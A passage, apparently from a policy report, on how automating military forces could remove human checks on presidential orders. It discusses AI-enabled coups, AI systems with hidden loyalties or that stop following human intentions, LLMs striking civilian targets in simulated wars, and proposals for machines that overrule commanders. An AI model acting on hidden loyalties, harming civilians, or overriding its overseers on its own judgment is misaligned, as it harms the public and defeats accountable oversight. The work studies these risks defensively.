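Automation would have guarded better than Schlesinger did against one danger he feared, that Haig or another aide would try to give orders in Nixon's name. Software that checked for the president's own authorization could have rejected such orders without a telephone call, but it would not have protected the chain of command against Nixon himself.

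If software had carried out the orders, a private request to Brown would no longer have been enough. Schlesinger could have tried to have the software changed so that White House orders waited for his approval, but that would have required engineers and left a record, and Nixon could have ordered the change reversed.

### Thought experiment: Esper with forces that need no soldiers

If Trump had had several thousand ground robots at bases near Washington on 1 June 2020 but still had to consult his secretary of defense, Esper could have made almost the same argument. He could have said that the police and the National Guard could cope and that invoking the Insurrection Act would be a mistake, whether soldiers or robots were sent into the streets. His case might even have been stronger, since pictures of armed machines facing protesters would probably have alarmed the public more than pictures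 of soldiers.

His practical leverage would have shrunk. Moving the paratroopers looked like progress because it took planning and aircraft. If machines had already been in place, he would have had nothing similar to offer. A president with his own machines would also have had less need for the National Guard or the eleven states that sent troops, and a secretary's unwillingness to go along would have mattered less because the president could have acted without him.

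If Trump had not needed to consult Esper, the argument might never have happened. The Afghan withdrawal order shows that he was willing to sign a military order drafted without his senior advisers' knowledge. Milley had days to argue against that order, which he would not have had if it had gone to machines already in place.

### Thought experiment: Milley with an automated war room

How automation would have affected Milley's reminder to officers on 8 January 2021 to include him in the launch procedure depends on what the software replaced. If the procedure still required a conference of people, and software only connected the calls and prepared the messages, the reminder would have been almost unnecessary. The software would have called him every time, so a nervous officer could not have forgotten to call him or been rushed into skipping the call.

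If software instead checked the president's codes and sent the launch order itself, Milley would have no watch officer to look in the eye, and nobody who would find it hard to break a promise to telephone him. A program that lets the president skip the conference would skip it whenever he told it to. Milley could have insisted on the conference only by having somebody write it into the program beforehand, and a chairman has no authority to impose that requirement on a president.

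Milley's calls to General Li would still have been useful, because they did not depend on how American forces received orders. They would have lost their value if China had automated its own response to warning signs, because Li could not have used Milley's assurances to stop a program that was already raising the alert.

### Control at a single point

Torges, who writes for the research organization Forethought, applies this reasoning to a whole military. Armies can act as one because people at each level carry out orders from the level above. But if someone at the top goes mad, betrays the country or falls for a forged message, those same people can question, delay or refuse the order, so the damage does not automatically spread.

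Torges expects automation to remove human checks from the bottom of the chain of command upward. In the "loyal wingman" model, which the US Air Force is developing, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones, which replace the human pilots who would have flown alongside it. A drone "mothership" could then take an order to suppress the air defenses in an area and divide the work among a swarm, moving the human up another level. In principle, this could continue until one person sat above a fully automated force. Whoever controlled that position, whether a hacker, an insider planning a coup, or an AI system that had stopped following human intentions, would control the entire force.

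Torges thinks the danger begins before that limit. It depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force, and by default it grows each time a machine replaces a person. To illustrate, suppose an unlawful operation needs at least 90 percent of a force to take part, and each person who controls any of that force has a one-in-three chance of refusing. That chance is near the low end of what troops said about particular illegal orders in the 2025 survey.

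| Who controls the force | Average share that takes part | Chance that at least 90% takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 soldiers, each responsible for himself | 67% | Practically zero |
| 10 operators, each directing a tenth | 67% | About 10% |
| 1 operator directing all of it | 67% | 67% |

The average share of people who comply does not change with the size of the force, but the chance of getting nearly the whole force at once does. If the president can replace a single operator who refuses and try one more time, his chance of having the order carried out rises to 89 percent. The table assumes that people decide independently. If one refusal makes others easier, the table understates the difference between large and small groups, because a thousand soldiers are even less likely to act together, while a lone operator has no one's example to follow.

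Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove a political check on leaders. Even dictators have had to win and keep the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, but AI systems loyal to one leader could replace those people. The paper also warns about systems whose hidden loyalties testing fails to find, and about a few people having sole access to the most powerful AI. In one scenario, a military buys robots in a hurry during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander in chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president but give no clear guidance on which comes first. The robots therefore carry out an illegal order in some circumstances, though nobody set out to build a force for a coup.

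That scenario is closer to the three American cases than a hacker's plot would be, because the president in it has real authority and good reason to think his forces should obey him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that the AI they describe was far beyond what existed when they wrote. They also expect pressure to make military systems follow the law, and close scrutiny of anything the armed forces deploy. But they think competition could still lead governments to deploy such systems before adequate safeguards exist. Torges similarly argues that once one country automates its forces, its rivals may feel they have no choice but to follow.

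Both works come from the same organization, and both are arguments about the future, not findings. Nuclear forces are a partial precedent, though. Torges says that no single illegal order can cause a catastrophe in today's militaries, which may be true of armies but understates the danger from nuclear forces. If Blair's description is right, a president and a few officers on shift could start a nuclear war, and the crews could not tell a sane order from a mad one. Torges himself turns to nuclear command for ideas about safeguards. The nuclear arsenal suggests that a country can live for decades with very concentrated control, but it does not show how much the few people still in the chain contributed to that outcome.

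### Replies to the single-point argument

Some checks come from people above those who carry out orders, and automation need not affect them. A president with automated forces would still have a secretary of defense, lawyers, a Congress that funds those forces, and courts. In 2020 the decisive exchange probably took place in the Oval Office, before any soldier had a choice to make. These remaining checks are the best reason to doubt that automated execution would make a president all-powerful. But the people at that level are the easiest for him to replace, and he listens to them partly because he needs them. Attorney General Barr's legal objection carried weight in 2020 because soldiers and commanders might have asked whether the deployment was lawful, which machines would check only if someone had built them to.

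Automated forces also need people to arm, fuel, repair and connect them. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to direct the services on new career fields for robotics, so automation creates some military jobs as it removes others. Mechanics can strike or desert, but they usually do their work before an order comes and may not know what the next one will be. Their refusal could weaken a president's control over weeks, but it could not stop vehicles that were already fueled and armed.

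It may also be a long time before machines can control a city. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) thinks autonomous weapons may work in the air or on the open ocean but not in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorized them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He took responsibility, and argues that a person should still make such decisions, with AI pointing out contradictions in the evidence.

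If Ramos is right, a president who wanted to occupy a capital would still need thousands of soldiers. But his argument is about whether machines can judge targets well, and a president who did not care about mistakes might send the machines anyway. And an air campaign abroad does not require soldiers on the streets. The Army is less skeptical of autonomous machines than Ramos is. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes an October 2026 memorandum that calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028.

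Software also keeps records that people would rather not keep. A log of each instruction, with its time and sender, could have shown what Schlesinger told the chiefs, who ordered the police to clear Lafayette Square, and whether anyone countermanded Ford's *Mayaguez* raids. It might also deter a president who knew investigators would read it.

The Pentagon has not shown that it will keep such logs consistently or let outsiders see them, and even with perfect logs, investigators would learn of an order only after the machines had carried it out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes what officials working on ten military AI projects told the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use, and four said their project's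 requirements did not follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI. The office responsible for teaching those guidelines had filled three of its ten approved posts. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

The hardest objection to answer is that soldiers nearly always obey, so replacing them with machines would remove a check that hardly existed. Commanders carried out Nixon's unexplained nuclear alert in 1969, and nobody tested Schlesinger's arrangement or Milley's.

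Refusals are a poor measure of the check, though, because a president who expects his generals to refuse may never give the order. Esper says Trump asked why soldiers could not shoot protesters in the legs. If he did, it matters that he was asking people who would have had to find soldiers willing to do it. No one knows how often presidents have dropped such ideas because they needed other people to carry them out, so no one knows how much of the check automation would remove. Automation would probably weaken it most for the orders that presidents are most ashamed to explain.

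### Where American policy stands

The main Pentagon policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service notes that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that human judgment does not require manual control. A person can exercise it by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

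Three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They include the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretary for policy. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend bases against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Congress requires the Pentagon to report any waiver, explain changes to the directive that requires these reviews within 30 days of making them, and report each year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

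These rules deal with accidents much better than with reckless orders. The directive's stated aim is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". It requires weapons to act as commanders and operators intend, and to stop or request instructions if they cannot. A strike that the president intends is not such a failure. The directive also excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. Software that turns a president's instruction into tasks for other units may therefore fall outside it, although it could do more than any missile to take the officers who relay orders out of the process.

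Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A defense official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, but the department's own definitions include weapons that need no operator after activation.

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update must make sure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. Read literally, that definition would prevent the Pentagon from treating a program as a link in the chain, and would leave unlawful objectives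 outside it. But it does not require anyone between the president and an operator. After a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons, the memorandum is also meant to prevent any company from switching off AI that the military depends on.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later, worried that a hasty revision would shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But a reliable weapon would still carry out a reckless president's order.

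The 2023 text may no longer be current, because it is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline. It was probably still in force in June. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said in March that a Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. But the Congressional Research Service listed the requirement as policy later that month, and so did Bloomberg's report in June.

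According to that report, a revision of the military's targeting doctrine, approved in April without public announcement, looks ahead to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. The revision says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The revision and the Pentagon's reply can both be true, because the passages on autonomy come from a chapter about the future.

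AI already plays a large part in planning. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which Davidovic quotes, calls for agents to support battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, the department offered a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. In June it announced a network of AI agents for commanders. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. That pace leaves little time for anyone to ask why a particular target is on the list, even though many officers work in parallel and had probably studied some of the targets for years. Davidovic cautions that it is unclear how much militaries have used agents to combine battlefield data, and the public evidence does not show how often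 commanders change what the software proposes.

Hegseth also wants to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September 2026. Vincent obtained a memo that sets a target of October 2027 for the command to begin operating and a deadline of 7 January for giving Trump a nominee for commander. The memo says that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers where Congress does not grant those he wants for the command. It is too early to call the plan a step toward Torges's single point, because the command's stated mission is mostly to build and supply unmanned systems, and nobody has said that its commander would control every drone in use. The commander would need Senate confirmation and would be one more person who could object to an order.

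Nuclear policy has been stricter. In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2024 framework, issued alongside Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, forbade agencies to use AI to remove that human. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The rescission does not mean anyone plans automated launches, and Trump also ordered a classified annex that may cover the subject. The Senate's annual defense bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but the bill had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in June.

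How well any such rule protects the checks Milley relied on depends on its wording. A ban on letting AI decide to launch would be satisfied if the president made the decision, so software could still confirm his identity, write the launch order and send it to the crews. The 2022 promise went further because it also covered the people who carry out the decision, including the officer in the war room who might telephone the chairman.

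## Written rules and machine refusal as replacements

A law specifying who must approve an order could publicly establish the kind of check Schlesinger tried to impose privately, and it would also bind his successors. The best-known proposals concern nuclear weapons. Newer ones call for similar limits built into automated forces, or for machines designed to refuse certain orders.

### Certification and congressional approval

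In a 2018 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed that a president should need two certifications before using nuclear weapons first. The secretary of defense would certify that the order was valid, meaning it came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. A president responding to a nuclear attack would not need either.

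Under such a rule, the officers in the war room would check for the certificates, as they already check the president's codes, and hold any first-use order that lacked them. They would not have to decide whether the president was sane or whether a strike was proportionate. In 2021 Milley could only ask those officers to include him, and Trump could probably have told them not to. If the law required certification, a first-use order that bypassed the two officials would be unlawful for that reason alone.

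The certificates would cover whether the order was authentic and legal, but not whether it was wise. A secretary who heard the president give the order would have to certify it as authentic even if the president was slurring his words. An attorney general might honestly conclude that a reckless strike on a remote missile base was legal. In practice, the requirement would ensure that two senior civilians heard of the order and could argue with the president or resign instead of signing. A resignation would hold up the launch until a successor signed.

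Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, first introduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act in 2016 and have reintroduced it several times. It would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. The 2017 version defined a first strike as one made without the president determining that the enemy had already launched a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally, so the president would still judge whether the restriction applied.

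The constitutional objection is that Congress cannot make the commander in chief's choice of weapons in a war depend on the consent of legislators or of his own subordinates. Supporters reply that the Constitution lets Congress declare war and make rules for the armed forces, and that starting a nuclear war is more than a choice of tactics. The courts have never settled the matter. Certification is probably easier to defend than congressional approval, because both certifiers work for the president and he can dismiss them. But that also makes it a weaker check. In 1973, two officials refused Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, and a third carried it out.

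The need for speed is a serious objection only in some crises. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders may have only minutes to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land, but days or weeks in other situations. Both proposals therefore exempt the response to an attack. Two telephone calls would rarely ruin a first strike that the president had been considering for days, but a debate in Congress might, because it would warn the target. Allies who rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first if they are losing a conventional war might also doubt that threat if carrying it out required a vote.

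The exemption for retaliation might let a president start a war without a certificate in response to a false alarm. In November 1979, a training program made American warning screens show a large Soviet attack that did not exist. A president who responded to such a warning would believe he was retaliating.

### Three safeguards for automated forces

Torges groups the safeguards that nuclear states have developed, and that militaries could adopt for AI, under three headings.

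Integrity of command means that a force acts only on genuine orders. Engineers protect it by authenticating orders cryptographically and securing the systems that carry them. Containment limits the damage if someone takes over part of the network. For example, each controller might reach only the drones in one region, and units might run different software so that a single flaw could not disable or capture them all. Soundness of command concerns whether the order itself is acceptable. It requires more than one party to agree before the force is committed, or lets those further down the chain of command refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

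Commanders have reason to want the first two because both protect their control. A president loses power if a hacker can forge his orders, and a general who contains a break-in keeps the rest of his drones. Soundness takes power away from the commander, who typically has to agree to it. The military's two-person rule fits this pattern because it binds launch crews but not the president.

Torges's distinction is persuasive, though commanders may like containment less than he suggests. Splitting a force into compartments makes it harder to coordinate, and he expects militaries to seek integration because it makes them faster. Containment also does little to restrain a president who can send the same order to every compartment, unless each compartment has its own human commander who could refuse.

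A president might still accept a limit on his own orders. He may want to bind a successor he fears, or to reassure the public before putting armed machines on American streets. Congress could also refuse to pay for the machines unless he accepts a limit. Such a limit is easiest to get before the machines are deployed, while the president still needs the money.

### Working out a rule for one automated unit

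Suppose the Army keeps 200 armed ground vehicles at a base outside Washington, and software can send them into the city on the president's order. Also suppose Congress requires multi-party authorization, a lock that blocks an order until more than one person approves it. The vehicles cannot leave the base with their weapons enabled unless the order carries digital signatures from the secretary of defense, the attorney general and the head of Northern Command, which defends North America. The secretary judges whether the deployment is needed, the attorney general whether it is lawful, and the commander whether the vehicles can do the job without killing bystanders.

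Congress must also decide how many of the three have to sign. The calculation uses two invented figures: each can be reached in time nine times out of ten, and each would approve a wrongful order two times in three. It also treats the three as independent.

| Signatures required | Chance of reaching enough holders in time | Chance that a wrongful order passes if all are reached |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, who must sign | 90% | 67% |
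| Two holders, both must sign | 81% | 44% |
| Three holders, all must sign | 73% | 30% |
| Three holders, any two must sign | 97% | 74% |

Requiring any two of three signatures copes best with an absent official, but it is also the weakest check. The president can ignore one refusal, and a wrongful order passes more often than it would with a single holder. A better rule is to require all three signatures and give each holder a deputy who can sign if the holder is out of reach. If the deputies are as easy to reach as the holders, the chance of getting three signatures in time rises from 73 to 97 percent. But someone other than the president must decide whether a holder is out of reach. Otherwise, he could send a reluctant attorney general on a long flight and ask the deputy to sign.

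Dismissal is harder to guard against. If all three must sign and the secretary refuses, the president can fire him. If the power to sign then passes immediately to whomever the president names, one replacement with the same odds of approving raises the chance of getting a wrongful order through from 30 to 59 percent. A replacement whom the president picked because he will sign raises it to 74 percent. Congress could instead give the power to the Senate-confirmed deputy and make any other appointee wait 30 days for it. Under this rule, Christopher Miller, whom Trump chose over Esper's deputy in 2020, could not have signed for his first 30 days. The president could fire the deputy too, but the public would see each dismissal.

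A signatory outside the executive branch, such as the speaker of the House, would be much harder for the president to remove, but the courts would probably not allow such a role. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive duties to an official whom it has the power to remove.

The Army would certainly request an emergency exception. If the exception lets the president act alone whenever he decides there is an emergency, the rule is worthless in the case it was written for. Trump could easily have called the 2020 riots an emergency. A narrower exception might let the vehicles defend their own base against attack but never leave it without the signatures. Congress could also let them leave for one hour if a signatory had died, and require the software to recall them after that hour unless the surviving signatories approved.

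Even a narrow exception depends on who can rewrite the software. A president who cannot get three signatures may order a technician to delete the requirement, so changing the lock must require the same signatures as a deployment. He might still find someone willing to break that rule, but he would need engineers and time, and would leave evidence for investigators. The lock would therefore restore some of the obstacles that automation removed.

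### The bills of 2026

MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* summarizes rules that several Democratic senators have proposed for military AI. Adam Schiff of California introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, or HALO Act, on 8 June. It would require a designated human commander to keep ultimate authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons that use AI. The Pentagon would have to record how its people made decisions and selected targets, and review weapons before developing or fielding them and again after significant changes to the AI.

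The bill would also write into law some existing Pentagon limits, including a ban on removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. It would protect people who report misuse of AI and let them do so anonymously. Those provisions might help more than the requirement for human authority. A president could satisfy that requirement by finding one willing commander, because the HALO Act, as MeriTalk describes it, does not require a second person. He would find it harder to plan around an engineer who could safely report a presidential order to change the software.

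Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act comes closer to multi-party authorization because it would require senior Pentagon officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorization and forbid using AI to authorize a nuclear launch. Mark Kelly, whom Hegseth had tried to punish for the video about illegal orders, took a quicker route by adding a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

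Supporters of such laws have reasons beyond restraining presidents. In *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a legal minimum of human involvement would keep the military effective. Autonomy is most useful when communications fail or events move very fast. ARI points out that current AI is also most dangerous then, because its technical weaknesses matter most, operators are most inclined to trust it, and no human is there to catch a mistake. That is a good reason to require more than a human's formal approval, since a commander who approves whatever the software recommends checks neither the software nor the president.

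### The case for machines that refuse

If automation removes the soldiers who might refuse an illegal order, engineers could try to design the machines to refuse such orders. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) makes one of the fullest legal arguments for this. International law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Grimal and Pollard argue that once a machine can recognize that an attack is unlawful when a human commander has not, the duty to take precautions will require commanders to use the machine and respect its refusal.

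They compare such a machine to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when the pilot has raised it too far. They acknowledge that the comparison also points to a danger, since a malfunctioning anti-stall system led regulators to ground Boeing's 737 Max in 2019.

Grimal and Pollard propose "robot rules of engagement" that would divide the decision among several independent systems, each making one determination. The machine would keep checking the target and whether the expected harm to civilians was proportionate. It would also look for signs that the order came from a human flaw, such as a wish for revenge or self-preservation. If it found human error, it should reject even a command that complied with the law of war. Grimal and Pollard apply the idea in its most extreme form to a nuclear launch.

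This goes well beyond an American officer's duty to refuse unlawful orders. It would cover the case that worried Schlesinger and Hering, a lawful order from a president who has lost his judgment. But it would give software a power that Congress has never given a general. Software would also be poorly equipped to use that power, because it would have to judge the president's motives from only an order and perhaps a recording of his voice.

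The law-following AI proposal, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, is narrower. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal as saying that designers should make AI agents reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. The argument draws on agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Human employees must obey the law whatever their employer wants, and the rest of agency law assumes that they have this duty. An employer who replaced them with software that had no such duty could profit from crimes that people would have refused to commit. Similarly, a president who replaced soldiers with obedient machines could have illegal orders carried out that soldiers would have refused.

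Yuval Shany, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about weapons. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow the law of war better than soldiers do, but they object to autonomous weapons because the law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants without obliging them to. They cite George Orwell, who held his fire in the Spanish Civil War when an enemy soldier ran past half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been legal, and a weapon that applied the law perfectly would have fired.

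A machine that refused every unlawful order would still carry out every lawful one, and the orders that Esper and Milley feared in 2020 might well have been lawful. Designers could program a machine to spare a man in the situation Orwell described, but they would have to foresee it and decide in advance that mercy was right. Shany and Shereshevsky value the fact that a soldier may decline to shoot for reasons nobody planned. They concede that soldiers also act on anger and cruelty, so this freedom can cause deaths as well as prevent them.

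### Who would buy such a weapon, and who would write its rules

States have strong reasons to reject a weapon that might refuse to fire. They buy weapons to defend themselves, and an enemy could try to trick a refusing machine by making lawful targets look like schools. Rivals whose machines never refused would have an advantage. But governments already accept soldiers who must refuse some orders and weapons that will not fire without the right code, because refusals are rare and commanders know roughly when to expect them. A machine's refusals would have to be about as predictable.

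It would be difficult to build a machine that refuses unlawful orders without also refusing many lawful ones, because unlawful orders are probably rare. If a force received 100,000 orders, of which 100 were unlawful, a machine that caught 95 percent of the unlawful orders and wrongly refused 2 percent of the lawful ones would refuse 95 orders correctly and 1,998 by mistake. About 21 of every 22 refusals would be errors. Limiting refusal to manifestly unlawful orders would reduce the errors, but would also let through orders whose legality depends on a disputed fact or a clever legal opinion.

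Commanders faced with those errors would demand an override. If the president holds it, a refusal becomes a warning he can dismiss, though it may still make him pause and may leave a record. If the override needs a second person, the machine's refusal triggers multi-party authorization, which may be its best use. The software would then only need to identify orders that a human lawyer should see, and do so well enough, without having to be right about the law.

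Someone must also write the rule, and Grimal and Pollard show how far national standards differ. An American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while in Germany an order must also respect human dignity and serve an official purpose. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) makes the general point that engineers can design AI to refuse commands, but people disagree about which constraints should apply.

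The dispute over the boat strikes shows why it matters who writes the rule. A machine programmed to accept the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would have carried out the strikes, so the president's own lawyers would have controlled its refusals. One that assessed legality independently might have refused, but then a program would have overruled the Justice Department on a question that divided lawyers.

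In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in business and government. They argue that an organization that writes all the rules for its own AI agents can control which resources the agents reach, but that this does not settle what authority the agents act under. They propose an independent registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person. Software would check each act, as it happens, against rules that are kept current with the law. In a military, such a registry could stop a secretary of defense from quietly removing a machine's duty to refuse, but it would also create a new office that a president could bring under personal control.

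Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that advanced AI agents may come to write and interpret laws as well as follow them, including the laws that govern AI. If one AI system drafted the legal opinion for a military deployment and another relied on it in deciding whether to refuse, agreement caused by a shared bias could be mistaken for independent confirmation.

### How language models have behaved

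The best-documented test of language models in this area examines how they choose targets, not whether they refuse orders. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 act as national leaders in simulated conflicts. He ran 90 multi-turn simulations across three regions of the world, counting how often the models chose to strike civilian objects and scoring how much civilian harm each tolerated.

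All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also became more tolerant of harm as a crisis went on, with the average score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This is worrying for anyone hoping to rely on machine refusal, because a president's most dangerous orders are likely to come late in a crisis.

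The models chose these targets themselves, so the results do not show that they would have obeyed an unlawful order. A model that picks a bad target when planning might still object if a commander named the same target. The models were also ordinary commercial versions with no military training, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how military versions would behave. All three are old by the standards of late 2026, so their breach rates are a poor guide to current models. The difference between LLaMA and Gemini is likely to matter for longer. If two models on sale at the same time can differ almost fourfold in how often they strike civilians, a government's choice of supplier affects how restrained its model will be.

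A test of whether an AI model refuses unlawful military orders would need pairs of orders that differ in one legally important fact, such as whether a building is a barracks or a hospital. It would have to count refusals of lawful orders as well as obedience to unlawful ones. It would also have to repeat the unlawful order with a reassuring legal opinion attached, because a model that refused the order alone but obeyed it with the opinion would restrain a president no more than a nervous junior officer would.

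### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI to the military can forbid certain uses in its contract or train the model to decline them. Anthropic has done both with Claude.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have. Anthropic writes that people who seized power illegitimately have traditionally needed many others to cooperate, and it wants Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands". It wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic judges legitimacy partly by whether someone gains power through a fair process, remains accountable to courts and elections, and acts openly.

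This comes close to the danger Schlesinger imagined, a president using troops to stop Congress from removing him. It applies less clearly to a reckless strike abroad, which may not break any rule about who holds power. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialized models do not fully fit it. The public therefore cannot assume that a version built for the military would refuse in the same cases.

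Anthropic's contract terms caused the open quarrel with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In February 2026 the company rejected Hegseth's demand that it drop those limits, Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports. On 3 March, four days after announcing the decision, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their military work.

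Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation. She ruled that it violated the company's freedom of speech and that the government had wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

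According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The court also held that the statute did not require Anthropic to have any hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

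Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds facts that make the danger look smaller. Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited, and the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates, a standard by which the maker of almost any AI model could be a risk.

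The Pentagon's best argument is that a private company nobody elected should not be able to rule out, in the middle of a war, a use of force that Congress has left lawful. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a more practical objection on 20 November. He complained that Anthropic would not allow its software to be used for battlefield management or weapons development, although the Pentagon's suppliers include weapons makers. Those restrictions go well beyond the two exclusions at the start of the dispute, and if his account is accurate, the Pentagon has a stronger case for buying elsewhere.

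In its 13 October request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its statements on AI safety and had not followed a proper procedure before acting, Adevărul reports. The company also said that the judges had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors so that it could apply to any contractor. A week later, seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported Anthropic. They wrote that Hegseth had reached his conclusion first and found reasons afterwards, and warned that companies would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them excluded.

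One clear advantage of a supplier's refusal over informal screening is that the government knows about it before signing the contract. But it is also imprecise. A company can rule out a whole category of use, but it may never learn of a particular order on a classified network, and it can't tell whether the president who gave it was drunk. The military kept using Claude to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. A president who dislikes Anthropic's limits can also turn to another company, since by July 2025 the Pentagon had signed AI contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well, according to Drinkall.

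Refusing can also be expensive. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It could absorb that loss because investors paid more than $80 billion for its shares when it went public on 19 November, but a small drone maker that depended on military contracts probably could not.

On 18 November the administration asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case, saying that it raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). A victory for Anthropic would make it harder for the Pentagon to blacklist a company for its safeguards,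 but the Pentagon could still decline to buy a model that refuses orders.
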